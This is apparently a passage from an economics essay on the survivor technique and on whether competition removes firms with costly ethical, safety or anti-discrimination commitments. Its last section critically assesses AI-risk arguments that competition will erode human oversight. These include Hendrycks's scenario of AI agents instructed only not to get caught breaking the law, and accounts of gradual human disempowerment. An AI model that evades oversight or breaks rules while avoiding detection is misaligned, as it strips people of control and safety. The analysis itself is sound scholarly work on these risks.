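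Burns found in *Economies of Scale in Tobacco Manufacture, 1897–1910* that large tobacco factories had a substantial cost advantage and that the smallest efficient factory often needed close to 10 percent of the market. In those years a trust, American Tobacco, came to control most of the industry. Its power over prices could have kept it in business, but does not explain why it would prefer large factories to small ones, so the growth of large factories is fairly good evidence that they had lower costs.

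The technique is most convincing when a different method gives the same answer. In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Rogers applied it to conventional integrated steel mills that made over a million tons a year. The results were consistent with David Tarr's earlier engineering estimate that a mill had to make 6 million tons a year to reach the lowest cost.

William Shepherd objected in 1967 that the technique often gave ranges of efficient size that were very wide or changed from one period to the next. A wide range may be correct, though. Pollock (2005), in *Efficient Size and Firm Concentration*, quotes a review of the business historian Alfred Chandler's work, which cites a survey by F. M. Scherer and David Ross. Scherer and Ross found considerable evidence that firms of very different sizes are about equally efficient. They also tentatively concluded that a few large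 firms dominate American manufacturing industries more than economies of scale require. Pollock suggests that the market or political power that comes with size may explain this excess.

An unstable range is a bigger problem, and it arises partly because firms in the same industry often make different things. Hitchens (1974), in *Competition, Growth and Economies of Scale in the Ironfoundry Industry*, thought British foundries did such varied work that a single efficient size was unlikely. His survivor tests suggested at most that some sizes were too small. His figures show how changes in demand could distort such a test. Between 1963 and 1972, output of iron castings for tractors fell by 41 percent, while output of molds for steel ingots rose by 4 percent. If tractor castings came mainly from medium-sized foundries, those foundries would have lost share even if their costs were no higher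 than anyone else's.

Size classes can also gain or lose market share when size has no effect on growth. Suppose 100 companies each have 1 percent of an industry's sales, and every ten years a coin toss decides whether a company's sales double or halve. After 20 years, about 25 companies will have 2.56 percent each, 50 will have 0.64 percent and 25 will have 0.16 percent. No company had more than 2 percent at the start, but companies of that size now make 64 percent of all sales, so by the survivor technique that size would count as efficient.

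A researcher could avoid this mistake by following individual firms, since large ones in the example grow no faster than small ones. *Using the Survivor Technique to Estimate Returns to Scale* (Giordano, 2003) distinguishes survivor analysis from research on the growth of individual firms. Much of that research starts from Gibrat's law, that a firm's growth rate does not depend on its size.

### Private and social efficiency

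Shepherd, Bain and others also objected that the technique counts anything that helps a firm survive as efficiency. The chair workshop's contract for cheap wood, for example, let it open ten branches that each made five chairs a day, which was too many. A researcher who sorted workshops by output would see the five-chair class growing and conclude that five chairs a day was efficient.

Large firms may have similar advantages just because they are large. The encyclopedia article *Economies of Scale* describes savings that large firms get by using their buying power to pay suppliers less or by getting cheaper finance. These savings help the firm but not society, except perhaps through a fairer distribution of income if customers end up paying less. Regulation can also favor large firms. If a new rule costs every furniture maker 50,000 dollars a year, it adds 5 dollars to the cost of each chair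 for a firm that makes 10,000 chairs a year, but only 50 cents for a firm that makes 100,000. Small firms would then lose market share even if their other costs per chair were the same.

Stigler anticipated this objection. He meant efficiency from the owner's point of view, which includes coping with regulation, labor disputes and anything else the firm faces. He said that the technique did not identify the best size for society. *Optimum Plant Size in United Kingdom Industries* (1973) likewise describes its concept of efficiency as wider than the traditional one in the theory of the firm.

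This is a good answer for someone deciding how large a company to build, because a discount on wood is worth as much to the owner as a better saw. It does not help a government decide whether to allow a merger. It also does not cover luck, since a company that grew through luck has no advantage that another could get by growing to the same size. Atack, an economic historian, considered the estimates only descriptive even when the technique's assumptions hold.

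*Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market* goes further than Stigler, arguing that only the market, and no outside observer, can determine the best size for a plant or firm. But if that were true, nobody could discover that the market had kept the wrong size, and calling the survivors efficient would mean only that they had survived. The steel mill estimates are more informative because the engineering figure could have contradicted the market's result.

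### From sizes to ways of running a company

Economists have used the same reasoning to explain how companies organize themselves. Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen argued in 1983 that, unless the law requires otherwise, the form of organization that survives in an activity is the one that supplies what customers want at the lowest price while covering its costs. They noted that in large corporations, some people usually propose and carry out decisions while others approve and monitor them. They explained this as protecting shareholders, whose money the managers are risking. In small firms run by their owners, the same people usually do both.

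The contrast with small firms supports their explanation, but the prevalence of corporate boards is weak evidence by itself, because corporate law generally requires a board. Foss and Klein (2005), in *The Theory of the Firm and Its Critics*, complain more broadly that nearly all empirical work on the theory of the firm assumes, without testing, that the arrangements companies use are efficient. If that assumption is wrong, a researcher who infers from companies' practices which contracts suit which business may be recording the companies' mistakes.

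Oliver Williamson, a leading theorist of the firm, defended the assumption by arguing that companies tend to discover and undo inefficient arrangements, and do so faster when they have active rivals. He also proposed a less demanding standard, under which an arrangement counts as efficient unless someone can describe a feasible alternative and adopt it with an expected net gain. A bakery with old ovens may meet this standard because new ones would cost more than they saved. But a practice may also meet it only because nobody has thought of a better one.

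Klein and Lasse Lien tested the assumption in 2004. They reasoned that if many companies combine two industries, such as beer and soft drinks, the combination probably works well. A company should therefore be more likely to leave an industry that others rarely combine with its other businesses. Data on American companies in the early 1980s strongly confirmed this, even after Lien and Klein allowed for other characteristics of the firms and industries. However, many conglomerates were selling off businesses at the time, and Foss and Klein concede that some may have been following a fashion. Imitation could produce the same pattern, because companies that copy one another will abandon rare combinations whether or not those combinations are profitable.

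Researchers can compare companies' performance instead of relying on survival, but they have to account for companies choosing their own arrangements. For example, companies might buy their suppliers mainly in trades where suppliers are unreliable. Those companies could earn less than others but still more than they would have without the purchase. Foss and Klein describe studies that address this by first modeling which arrangement a company chooses and then estimating how that choice affects performance.

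General Motors shows why such comparisons are necessary. Winter wrote in 1991 that nobody should explain the company's size as the solution to a current organizational problem, because it resulted from a long series of events. The company was also a famous example of the multidivisional form, in which a head office supervises divisions that run much like separate businesses. Many large companies adopted this form, but the review that Pollock quotes describes studies of its economic success as equivocal.

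### What a common practice shows

Suppose 95 of a city's 100 bakeries close on Mondays. We can infer that bakeries can close on Mondays and stay in business, given the competition they face, but not that a bakery has to close on Mondays to succeed.

To show that closing on Mondays is better than opening, we would need to know how many bakeries started with each policy. Suppose that 95 of today's bakeries close on Mondays and 5 open. If 100 of each kind started ten years ago, closing looks far better. If only 95 and 5 started, then all of them survived, and the count reflects only what the owners chose at the start. Interviews with successful bakeries cannot settle this, because the bakeries that failed may have closed on Mondays just as often.

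Even if closing on Mondays is better than staying open all day, it may not be the best policy. Opening just for the morning might earn more, but perhaps no bakery has tried it. A bakery that opens on Mondays also would not necessarily fail. Like the workshops that make five chairs a day out of habit, it could stay in business as long as its profit covered the cost of opening on Mondays.

Stigler's survivor technique is better than a simple count because it measures changes in share. In the earlier example, where most new firms adopt a mediocre practice, a count would rank that practice higher, but the survivor technique would show the better one gaining share. Once the shares level off, the technique would show no difference between the two practices, even though firms with the better one would still be much more likely to survive.

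Survival is good evidence of efficiency only if we know the following:

- Which alternatives firms tried. Competition cannot favor one that nobody tried.
- How many firms started with each alternative. If 30 percent of all bakeries fail within a few years, one failure among those that open on Mondays means little, but five failures out of five would happen by chance only about once in 400 times. And if enough firms start, some will last for generations by luck, like Borel's coin players.
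- How long selection ran. If firms grow only from retained earnings, a class that earns 9 percent a year against its rivals' 10 will shrink from 10 percent of the industry to only about 9.6 percent in five years, a change that a researcher could easily miss.
- What else changed. A new regulation, a subsidy, a merger or a fall in the demand for tractors can make one kind of firm grow and another shrink when neither has become better or worse at its work.

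## Whether competition removes firms with costly ethical or safety commitments

Researchers using the survivor technique start with the firms that last and infer that their practices are efficient. A researcher can instead find firms that give up profit for some other purpose and check whether they close sooner. Economists have done this mostly with employers who discriminate. An employer who turns away good workers out of prejudice is morally very different from one who refuses to use a cheap but dangerous chemical, but both give up profit for a preference and compete with firms that do not.

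### Becker's prejudiced employer

The theory comes from Gary Becker's *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957). As the encyclopedia article *Discrimination, Economic* explains, he measured a prejudice by how much income a person will give up to avoid employing, working with or buying from members of a group.

Suppose men earn 120 dollars a day and women 100, although they do the same work equally well. A prejudiced employer acts as if a woman cost more than her wage. If he mentally adds 30 dollars, a woman seems to cost 130, so he hires only men. With ten workers, his prejudice costs him 200 dollars a day. An employer who adds only 10 dollars hires women and has lower costs. Pager (2016), in *Are Firms That Discriminate More Likely to Go Out of Business?*, quotes Kenneth Arrow's 1973 conclusion that in the long run "only the least discriminatory firms survive".

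But competition may stop removing prejudiced employers once the workers they reject can earn as much elsewhere. In his Nobel lecture, Becker (1992) explained that the wage gap will be much smaller than the prejudice if many companies can efficiently specialize in employing mainly women or mainly black workers. Suppose unprejudiced employers expand until they employ all the women, and everyone's wage settles at 110 dollars. The prejudiced employer then pays nothing extra to hire only men. He survives for the same reason as the workshop that always made three chairs, whose habit cost it nothing at a price of 40 dollars.

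Friedman had used a similar hypothesis in 1953 as an example of how economists and sociologists judge theories differently. He suggested that discrimination in employment is closely related to the degree of monopoly. In a competitive industry, he expected it to be significant only if workers' race or religion affected whether other employees would work with them or customers would buy the product. In those cases, employers maximize profit by discriminating. Friedman thought the hypothesis would appeal more to economists than to sociologists, but that neither group's background knowledge could settle whether it was true.

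### How such an employer can stay in business

Hellerstein, Neumark and Troske (1998), in *Market Forces and Sex Discrimination*, complained that people who cite Becker's conclusion neglect his conditions. Prejudice disappears from a perfectly competitive market only if enough potential employers are unprejudiced. If competition is weaker but new firms can enter, one unprejudiced employer may be enough, provided its unit costs do not rise as it grows. If no new firms can enter, prejudice may still disappear because unprejudiced buyers take over the existing ones.

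Takeovers work against some preferences better than others. Suppose a firm earns 100,000 dollars a year with an all-male workforce and could earn 120,000 by hiring women. If investors want a 10 percent return, an unprejudiced buyer would pay up to 1.2 million dollars for it. An owner who dislikes employing women should sell, because he could invest the 1.2 million elsewhere and earn 120,000 a year without employing anyone. But if the owner enjoys employing men and values this at 30,000 a year, keeping the firm is worth 130,000 a year to him. Becker called this taste for employing men nepotism and noted that the market for firms does not eliminate it.

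Ethical owners differ in the same way. An owner who only wants to avoid taking part in pollution can sell the factory to somebody who will pollute, but one who takes pride in running a clean factory has a reason not to sell.

An owner with a costly preference has to accept a lower return to keep the firm, and whether she can do so depends on how much of the capital is her own. Suppose a workshop in a competitive market needs 100,000 dollars of capital, the going return is 10 percent, and the owner's preference costs 4,000 dollars a year. The workshop then earns 6,000 a year before interest. If all the capital is hers, she gets 6 percent and can continue for as long as she likes. If she is unusually thrifty, she could even keep her market share by reinvesting more of her profit than her rivals do. But if she borrowed 70,000 of the capital at 10 percent, she owes 7,000 a year in interest and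 loses 1,000.

Market power makes a costly preference easier to afford but does not reduce its cost. Essential Scholars' *Essential UCLA School of Economics* (2023) recounts how, in 1962, Alchian and Reuben Kessel asked why monopolies discriminated against black people more often than competitive firms did, a pattern Becker had noted. The pattern was puzzling because a monopolist who pays 200 dollars a day for his prejudice is 200 dollars a day poorer, just like anyone else. Alchian and Kessel's answer was that governments often limit what monopolies may earn. If a regulated utility cannot keep another 200 dollars of profit, its managers lose nothing by spending the money on their prejudices.

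### American factories

Hellerstein and colleagues matched workers' answers in the 1990 census to the records of 3,089 American manufacturing plants. If employers' prejudice keeps women's wages below the value of what they produce, plants with more women should be more profitable. The table shows how many percentage points higher profit was, as a share of sales, in plants where women's share of the workforce was 10 percentage points higher. It groups plants by their share of their industry's output, a proxy for market power.

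| Plant's share of industry output | Difference in profit rate |
|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | +0.2 |
| Second quarter | −0.3 |
| Third quarter | +0.9 |
| Highest quarter | +1.6 |

Only the last figure is clear evidence of a link. The pattern fits Friedman's hypothesis, but it does not show that competition drove prejudiced owners out of the other plants. Such owners may never have entered those markets, or may have hired women because they could not afford to refuse.

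To test for selection, Hellerstein and colleagues followed the plants with the most market power from 1990 to 1995. Those with more women did not grow significantly faster, and those with fewer women were not significantly more likely to change owners. In the version published in 2002, they again reported that discriminating employers had not been punished through slower growth or buyouts.

They warned that five years might be too short, and the estimates are also imprecise. With the most detailed industry controls, a 10-point higher share of women could have been associated with anywhere from about 5 points less sales growth over the whole period to 4 points more, so the study could easily have missed an advantage of half a percent a year. Selection through growth is also hard to detect among plants with market power. Selling more lowers their price, so even a very profitable plant may have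 no reason to expand.

### Austrian start-ups

New firms usually have less market power than established firms and fail more often. Weber and Zulehner (2009), in *Competition and Gender Prejudice*, used Austrian social security records to follow 29,935 firms that started between 1978 and 2003. They measured prejudice by the share of women among a firm's employees about a year after it started, relative to the industry average. Women working full-time earned about 22 percent less than men in 2003 to 2005, and about 12 percent less after adjusting for education, experience and type of job, so avoiding hiring women was probably expensive.

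Weber and Zulehner (2014) found that the quarter of firms with the lowest share of women for their industry had an exit rate about 20 percent higher than firms with a typical share. Having more women than is typical made no difference to the exit rate.

They translated the higher exit rate into closing 18 months earlier, which makes selection sound faster than it was. They based this figure on a median survival time of 6.25 years, but that median includes the nearly half of firms that were still open when the data ended in 2006. About 26 percent of firms definitely closed, and another 27 percent disappeared from the data but may not have closed. Since the average firm stayed in the data for 8.7 years, between 3 and 6 percent closed each year, depending on how many of the disappearances were closures. A rate one fifth higher removes only an extra 0.6 to 1.2 percent of the firms with a low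 share of women each year. At that pace, their number would take roughly 55 to 115 years to halve relative to the others, even if no new ones started.

New discriminatory firms did start. In Weber and Zulehner's model, prejudiced employers keep entering the market because they do not know what their prejudice will cost them, so discrimination persists even though the market keeps removing the worst offenders. Weber and Zulehner therefore did not think that competition made laws against discrimination unnecessary. The employers in the model also overestimate how much men produce. An employer who knew the cost and was willing to pay it would not leave just because he learned the truth.

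A low share of women is a rough measure of prejudice in a small firm. If half of all applicants are women, an unbiased employer who hires five people has a 19 percent chance of hiring no more than one woman. For an employer who hires 15, the chance of hiring no more than three women is below 2 percent. Weber and Zulehner found a stronger effect in larger firms, as we would expect if chance obscured the effect in small ones.

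Chance is a bigger problem for their other finding, that surviving firms that started with few women increased their share of women the most over the first five years. They interpreted this as employers learning from the market, but a firm that happened to start with no women could only increase its share, so some of the increase would have occurred without any learning.

Other differences between the firms could explain the higher exit rate. Women may prefer employers that look stable, and managers who avoid hiring women may also be bad at other parts of their job. Firms with more women may also have gained flexibility from part-time work, but the records did not include working hours. In industries with little part-time work, the effect was somewhat smaller but still significant.

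Weber and Zulehner also used the share of women among all new hires in the same region and industry to predict how many women a firm would employ for reasons unrelated to its owner's views. Firms that employed fewer women for such reasons seemed to have a similar disadvantage, though in the simplest version of the test the margin of error was too wide to rule out no effect. If the disadvantage is real, having a more expensive workforce hurt firms whether or not their owners were prejudiced.

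### New York employers after a hiring audit

Pager had a more direct measure of discrimination. In 2004, she and her colleagues sent teams of three young men, one white, one Latino and one black, to apply in person for jobs at 170 businesses in New York City. The researchers chose men who were similar in age, appearance and manner, and gave them matching fictitious resumes. The white applicants received a callback or job offer 31 percent of the time, the Latino applicants 25 percent and the black applicants 15 percent.

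She later found 139 of the employers in a commercial database of businesses. Thirty-three had favored the white or Latino applicant over the black one. By 2010, 36 percent of those 33 had gone out of business, compared with 17 percent of the rest. At these rates, if no new firms replaced them, the discriminating employers would halve in number relative to the others in about 16 years. That is several times faster than in Austria, but the period included the 2008 financial crisis, when Pager expected inefficient firms to be more likely to fail.

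The percentages correspond to 12 closures among the 33 employers that discriminated and 18 among the 106 that did not. The odds of closing were 2.8 times as high for the employers that discriminated, but with so few firms, the true figure could plausibly be from about 1.2 to 6.7. If three of the 12 had stayed open, the difference would not have been statistically significant. Size, sales and industry did not explain the difference, since the odds ratio was between 2.9 and 3.3 after Pager controlled for them.

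The effect also looks too large to be explained by the likely cost of the discrimination. Suppose 20 people apply for a job and the employer ignores five of them because they are black. On average, the best of the remaining 15 is only about an eighth of a standard deviation less able than the best of all 20. A loss that small seems unlikely to double a firm's chance of closing. Pager suggested, more plausibly, that employers who hire by "gut feeling" may also invest and manage their finances that way. She concluded that discrimination may not cause business failure but seems to reliably predict it.

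This explanation makes the study weaker evidence about ethical commitments. If careless management caused the closures, a company that deliberately spends money on a principle but is otherwise well managed may not fail at the same rate.

### Safe workplaces, quality standards and emissions tests

Prejudice usually gives an employer only satisfaction, but a safety measure can also prevent losses. Suppose a machine guard costs a factory 10,000 dollars a year and prevents injuries that would cost 15,000. If the factory would bear the whole cost of the injuries, the guard raises its profit by 5,000. But if insurers and the injured workers would bear 9,000 of that cost, the guard saves the factory only 6,000 and lowers its profit by 4,000.

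Mark Pagell and colleagues (2020), in "The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival", studied more than 100,000 organizations in Oregon over 25 years. In general, those that provided a safe workplace were less likely to survive and survived for less time. The organizations that otherwise had the best prospects gained the most from being unsafe. Pagell and colleagues concluded that society cannot rely on the market to make workplaces safe.

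The cost of safety is hard to infer from injuries alone. A factory with many orders works its people harder, hires beginners and runs its machines longer, so high demand may both cause more accidents and improve its chances of survival. But the result contradicts the view that safe firms generally outlast unsafe ones.

David Levine and Michael Toffel found the opposite pattern for a different kind of commitment. In "Quality Management and Job Quality" (2010), they compared companies that adopted ISO 9001 with a matched group that had not, in a sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. ISO 9001 is an international standard that requires a firm to document its procedures and check that it follows them. Adopters were far less likely to close, and those that survived grew faster in sales, employment and pay. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

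Matching can allow only for differences that researchers observe. A company that expects to close next year is unlikely to pay for certification, and a well-managed company will find certification easier. The standard may also have helped directly by bringing in customers, because some large buyers accept only certified suppliers.

Customers can also want less honesty. In "Customer-Driven Misconduct", Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Toffel (2013) examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests from more than 11,000 facilities in New York State. Drivers want their cars to pass, and the pollution from a falsely passed car mostly harms other people. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a considerably larger share of cars, and they were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. Leniency also seemed to help new garages enter the market.

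In the American factories, discrimination seemed to occur where competition was weak, whereas in these garages dishonesty was most common where competition was strong. Both results make sense if competition limits how far owners can follow their own preferences. Owners protected from rivals can act on a prejudice or a principle, but those with many rivals have to provide what customers want, including false certificates, at a price they will pay.

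### Theories of competition and morals

Andrei Shleifer explained in "Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?" (2004) how unethical conduct spreads when it cuts costs. His examples were child labor, corruption, excessive executive pay, manipulated company earnings and the commercial activities of universities. Suppose child labor saves a workshop 5 dollars on each chair. Workshops that use it expand, and the price of a chair falls from 40 dollars to 35. A workshop that refuses now loses at least 10 dollars a day, however many chairs it makes. Its owner must use child labor too, close, or cover the loss from other income.

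Shleifer also treated ethical behavior as something people buy more of when they are richer. Competition reduces owners' profits, so they can afford less ethical behavior. But competition also makes societies richer over time, and richer people may be more willing to pay for ethically made goods and to support laws against child labor. He therefore thought competition could improve conduct in the long run, even if conduct gets worse at first.

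Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole argued in "The Morality of Markets" (2024) that intense competition need not change how ethically firms behave if they care about the consequences of what they do. In the emissions tests, suppose a driver would pay 6 dollars extra to have a dirty car pass, and every garage owner would rather lose 10 dollars than pass it. An owner who wants to win the driver from a rival can cut her price by 6 dollars, which she would prefer to cheating. More garages would then lower prices without increasing false passes. If owners needed only 4 dollars to overcome their scruples, they would pass the car for the extra 6 even if there were few garages.

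This argument requires owners to be free to cut their prices. Suppose the law fixes the price so that every garage makes 20 dollars on a test. A garage cannot offer a discount, so it can attract the driver only by being lenient, and an owner who would give up only 10 dollars to avoid being lenient will do it for 20. Bennett and colleagues had similarly concluded that competition is especially likely to encourage misconduct when firms cannot compete on price.

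Dewatripont and Tirole made an exception for suppliers who are much more ethical than their rivals. If all the other garages are lenient, an honest one has to charge 6 dollars less to keep drivers with dirty cars. It can afford this discount while it makes 8 dollars on each test, but if competition reduces that margin to 3 dollars, the discount makes it lose 3 dollars per test. Intense competition may therefore force highly ethical firms and nonprofits to lower their standards, and Dewatripont and Tirole thought these suppliers might need protection. A firm is most exposed when its commitment is unusual, because a commitment that every competitor shares may not drive customers away from any of them.

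### Customers, workers and investors who pay for a commitment

Customers can share the cost of a firm's ethical commitment. Jens Hainmueller, Michael Hiscox and Sandra Sequeira (2015) tested this with coffee in an American grocery chain. Sales of the two most popular coffees were almost 10 percent higher with a Fair Trade label, which promises better terms for growers, than with a meaningless label. Buyers of the more expensive coffee kept buying it when its price rose by 8 percent. But when the price of the cheaper coffee rose by 9 percent, its sales fell by 30 percent. A roaster that paid growers more could therefore recover the money from some customers but not all.

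Workers may accept lower pay from an employer they admire. Vanessa Burbano (2016) found in experiments on two online job markets that people asked for less money after reading about an employer's social programs. They had only the employer's word for these programs, so a firm that merely claims to have a principle can also save money this way.

Investors can help firms with costly ethical commitments compete by avoiding companies they disapprove of. Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk (2009) found that pension funds and similar institutions held fewer shares in alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies, and that these shares earned higher returns than comparable ones. This suggests that such companies have to offer investors higher returns to raise money, which gives more acceptable companies a small advantage in raising capital. But investors who don't share the disapproval can earn those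 higher returns, so their wealth grows faster.

Each of these payments requires somebody to know and care what the firm does. A commitment can also increase a firm's profit by changing how rivals behave, but only if they recognize it.

### Experiments on competition and moral behavior

Field studies cannot easily separate competition from other differences between markets, so some researchers have run experiments. In "Morals and Markets", Armin Falk and Nora Szech (2013) let people in Bonn choose between money and the life of a laboratory mouse. Of those who decided alone, 46 percent let the mouse die for 10 euros. When a seller could bargain with a buyer, 72 percent of sellers agreed to a deal for that amount or less. With several buyers and sellers, the figure was 76 percent. Most of the increase appeared once people could trade, and adding more buyers and sellers raised the figure only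 slightly.

Björn Bartling, Roberto Weber and Lan Yao found more lasting moral concern in "Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?" (2015). Firms in their laboratory markets could make a product cheaply by harming a third person or spend more to avoid the harm. Many Swiss participants kept making and buying the harmless product, at a higher price, even when sellers faced stronger competition. Harmful production was more common in China, although participants there cared as much about other people as the Swiss did in non-market settings.

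Christoph Huber and colleagues (2023) invited research teams to propose their own tests of whether competition affects moral behavior, to find out how much such results depend on experimental design. They selected 45 of the 95 proposals at random and divided 18,123 online participants among them. In "Competition and Moral Behavior", they reported that competition made behavior slightly less moral on average, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. If half of people would behave honestly without competition, an effect of that size would reduce the share to about 46 percent.

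The effect varied between designs by much more than chance would explain, so a single experiment, such as the one with mice, is a poor guide to what competition does in general. No participant's firm could attract investors or go bankrupt over several years, so these experiments measure whether people change their conduct under competition, not which firms survive. Selection among companies could still be strong even if the average effect on individuals is small, provided the few companies that abandon their principles grow much faster than the rest.

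### Which commitments lasted

Among the companies in these studies, those that adopted the quality standard survived best. They had a certificate that buyers could recognize and many wanted. Customers had to want the commitment as well as recognize it. Drivers whose cars failed a test knew how strict the garage was, which gave them a reason to go elsewhere. Safe workplaces in Oregon mainly benefited workers who avoided an injury, but people rarely know which accidents they have been spared, so these workers had little reason to accept lower pay in return for safety.

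Commitments that nobody outside the firm rewards can survive only at the owner's expense. The evidence on discrimination suggests that owners can often pay for them for a long time. Five years of competition had no measurable effect on American plants that discriminated and had market power. In New York, 21 of the 33 employers that had discriminated were still in business six years later, after the worst recession in decades.

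## Selection arguments in writing on the loss of human control to AI

Several writers on AI risk expect that competition will keep owners from maintaining human control for long. They argue that firms in which people review, approve or limit what AI systems do will lose to firms that skip these steps, until people make few important decisions anywhere. As in Alchian's paper, nobody has to intend the result. The writers differ over whether competition selects firms, ways of running a firm, or the AI systems themselves.

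### The production web

In 2021, the AI researcher Andrew Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which tells one story in three versions. In the story, software that can analyze a company's cash flows and communications starts to recommend more profitable decisions, and managers find that it can do almost all of their work. Companies that don't automate their decisions "begin to fall behind", which pushes others to automate. The most automated companies close deals faster than the others and soon trade mainly with one another, forming what Critch calls a production web.

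Each company in the web roughly maximizes output in its industry. Its real objectives are settings that its developers tuned in the early days of the software boom, and its board can no longer tell whether the company serves people or only appeases them. Eventually the web uses up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need to live.

In the second version, software replaces engineers before managers. In the third, banks automate too and regulators demand detailed reports, but some countries attract the web with looser rules, and stricter countries either follow or lose importance. Critch wants to show that the order of events does not matter. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant that arrives even if one person wanders off or someone else takes the lead. If he is right, shutting down one company's AI would achieve little, because competition would push another company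 into its place.

In Critch's story, a way of producing things spreads, and firms are its users. He asserts that automated firms outgrow the others but does not estimate by how much. An automated company could use all its speed to benefit its shareholders. The disaster happens only if companies whose AI serves their owners grow more slowly than companies whose AI pursues output for its own sake, and Critch does not explain in the story why they would. He also cites research showing that competition over safety standards has sometimes raised them, and that it works differently across industries.

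### AI systems that spread

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applied selection to the AI systems themselves. He argued that they will meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection.

In Hendrycks's scenario, companies give their AI agents different limits. One agent must not break the law, while another must not get caught breaking it. The second has more options, so it generally does better. People check the agents' work carefully at first, but after months without a correction they drop the checks to save time. Companies that resist this are "outcompeted", and companies with weaker designs copy stronger ones. He calls the systems that spread best selfish, meaning that they spread at people's expense, whether or not they intend to.

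Having more options is an advantage only if nobody reacts to them. In Fershtman and Judd's model, owners earned more by committing their managers to a course that rivals could foresee. A company might similarly win customers because its AI cannot cheat them. Hendrycks also says that any resemblance between generations is enough for selection to work, but the earlier arithmetic of imitation showed that a trait can spread only if it is copied accurately enough.

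Hendrycks measures success by how widely a system spreads, not by what it earns for its user. Suppose one AI system earns a company 100,000 dollars a year and takes a week to replace, while another earns 80,000 and takes a year to replace. The second system spreads more easily because companies rarely get rid of it. But companies that use it earn 20,000 dollars less than rivals that use the first, so competition among firms works against it. Selection among AI systems and selection among firms can therefore favor different systems.

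He expects AI to evolve quickly because a system could change itself hundreds or thousands of times an hour. Markets respond more slowly. If investors check a company's profit every three months, its software may change many times between checks, and any selection among those versions has to depend on something else. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026), it depends on benchmark scores, because models with high scores attract users and funding. Benchmarks give quick results, but a model can score well without being profitable to use.

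The paper also contains an optimistic story, in which one trustworthy laboratory sells AI so good and so reasonably priced that others have little reason to develop their own. Hendrycks considers this highly improbable, but the story shows that his argument depends on competition among several developers.

### Firms, states and cultures that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) developed the argument most fully in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They observe that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people deliberately influence them by voting or choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think institutions' need for people's work is a more important reason. In the United States, wages and other labor income make up about 60 percent of national output, and consumer spending about 70 percent. If AI did the work, people would have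 less income to spend and could no longer pressure employers by striking.

They give four reasons why firms would hand decisions over to AI:

- AI will eventually make better and faster decisions about investments, suppliers and the use of resources. Companies that keep strict human oversight would "likely find themselves at a significant competitive disadvantage", possibly a fatal one.
- A company can copy software much faster than it can train people, so investors will prefer companies that rely on AI.
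- Minimum wages, income taxes and safety standards make human labor more expensive, while AI faces few comparable rules.
- People and companies will stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment.

The second and third reasons mainly favor replacing workers, which is different from giving up control. A company could replace all its clerks and still have a director approve every large payment. Only the first reason directly concerns oversight, and it applies only if oversight costs a firm more than it brings in or saves. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that people could oversee AI workers closely even if they wanted to, because the work would be too fast, large and complex.

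The paper makes a stronger claim in its summary than in its section on firms. In the summary, those who resist the pressure to reduce human involvement "will eventually be displaced by those who do not", whereas in the section on firms they would only probably be at a disadvantage. Neither passage estimates how large the disadvantage is or how long displacement would take.

Human-AI teams may also delay the process. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that people will probably have to compete with such teams before they compete with AI working alone. During that period, competition could favor firms that combine people and AI well over firms that remove people altogether.

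Kulveit and colleagues make similar arguments about states and culture. Governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gave them a reason to educate and listen to them. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and can ignore them more easily, and income from AI could have the same effect. Harmful ideas have depended on human communities to spread them, so an idea that ruined its community tended to disappear with it. AI systems that create and pass on ideas by themselves would weaken that limit.

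Kulveit and colleagues argue that states, markets and culture could make each other worse instead of correcting one another. Companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more people. If the government responds by taxing AI profits and supporting its citizens, they come to rely on a state that no longer needs their taxes. Rules that require human oversight would probably help only temporarily, because the more a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it, and a country that enforces it may fall behind countries that do not.

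This is the paper's most important addition to the selection argument. One of the argument's six premises is that the same behavior stays the most profitable as the market changes. If every firm that gives up human control helps make laws and customs more favorable to doing so, the practice could remain profitable however far it spreads. But governments can also turn against a practice. Kulveit and colleagues mention the tobacco industry's long campaign to shape policy and culture, and many countries eventually responded with advertising bans and high taxes. A serious accident caused by unsupervised AI could lead to similar restrictions.

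The table shows how the three texts treat the premises.

| | Critch | Hendrycks | Kulveit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What competition selects | Ways of producing | AI systems | Firms and practices, and also states and ideas |
| 1. The most profitable behavior already exists | Asserts it | Argues that companies will give AI different goals and limits | Assert it |
| 2. Behavior persists | Asserts it | Argues that developers build on earlier systems | Assert it for AI systems but not for firms |
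| 3. Profit governs growth and closure | Asserts it | Asserts it | Assert it, partly because investors prefer firms that use AI |
| 4. The same behavior stays the most profitable | Asserts it | Argues that selfish systems will exploit cooperative ones | Argue that markets, states and culture reinforce one another |
| 5. Survival depends on expected profit | Leaves it out | Replaces profit with how widely a system spreads | Leave it out |
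| 6. Selection is faster than change | Asserts only that regulators fall behind | Argues that AI generations are very short | Assert only that regulators may fall behind |

The fifth premise gets the least attention. Even if firms earned more on average by using AI without human control, they might also run a greater risk of ruin, and in the bankruptcy models a higher average profit does not always make up for that risk.

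### Exit, imitation and anticipation

Writers on AI often do not distinguish between three ways a practice could disappear. Firms that follow it may close (exit), they may copy rivals that have dropped it (imitation), or their managers may drop it because they expect it to become unprofitable (anticipation). Hendrycks describes exit and imitation, while Kulveit and colleagues describe exit and anticipation. Critch mainly describes firms that automate to avoid falling behind.

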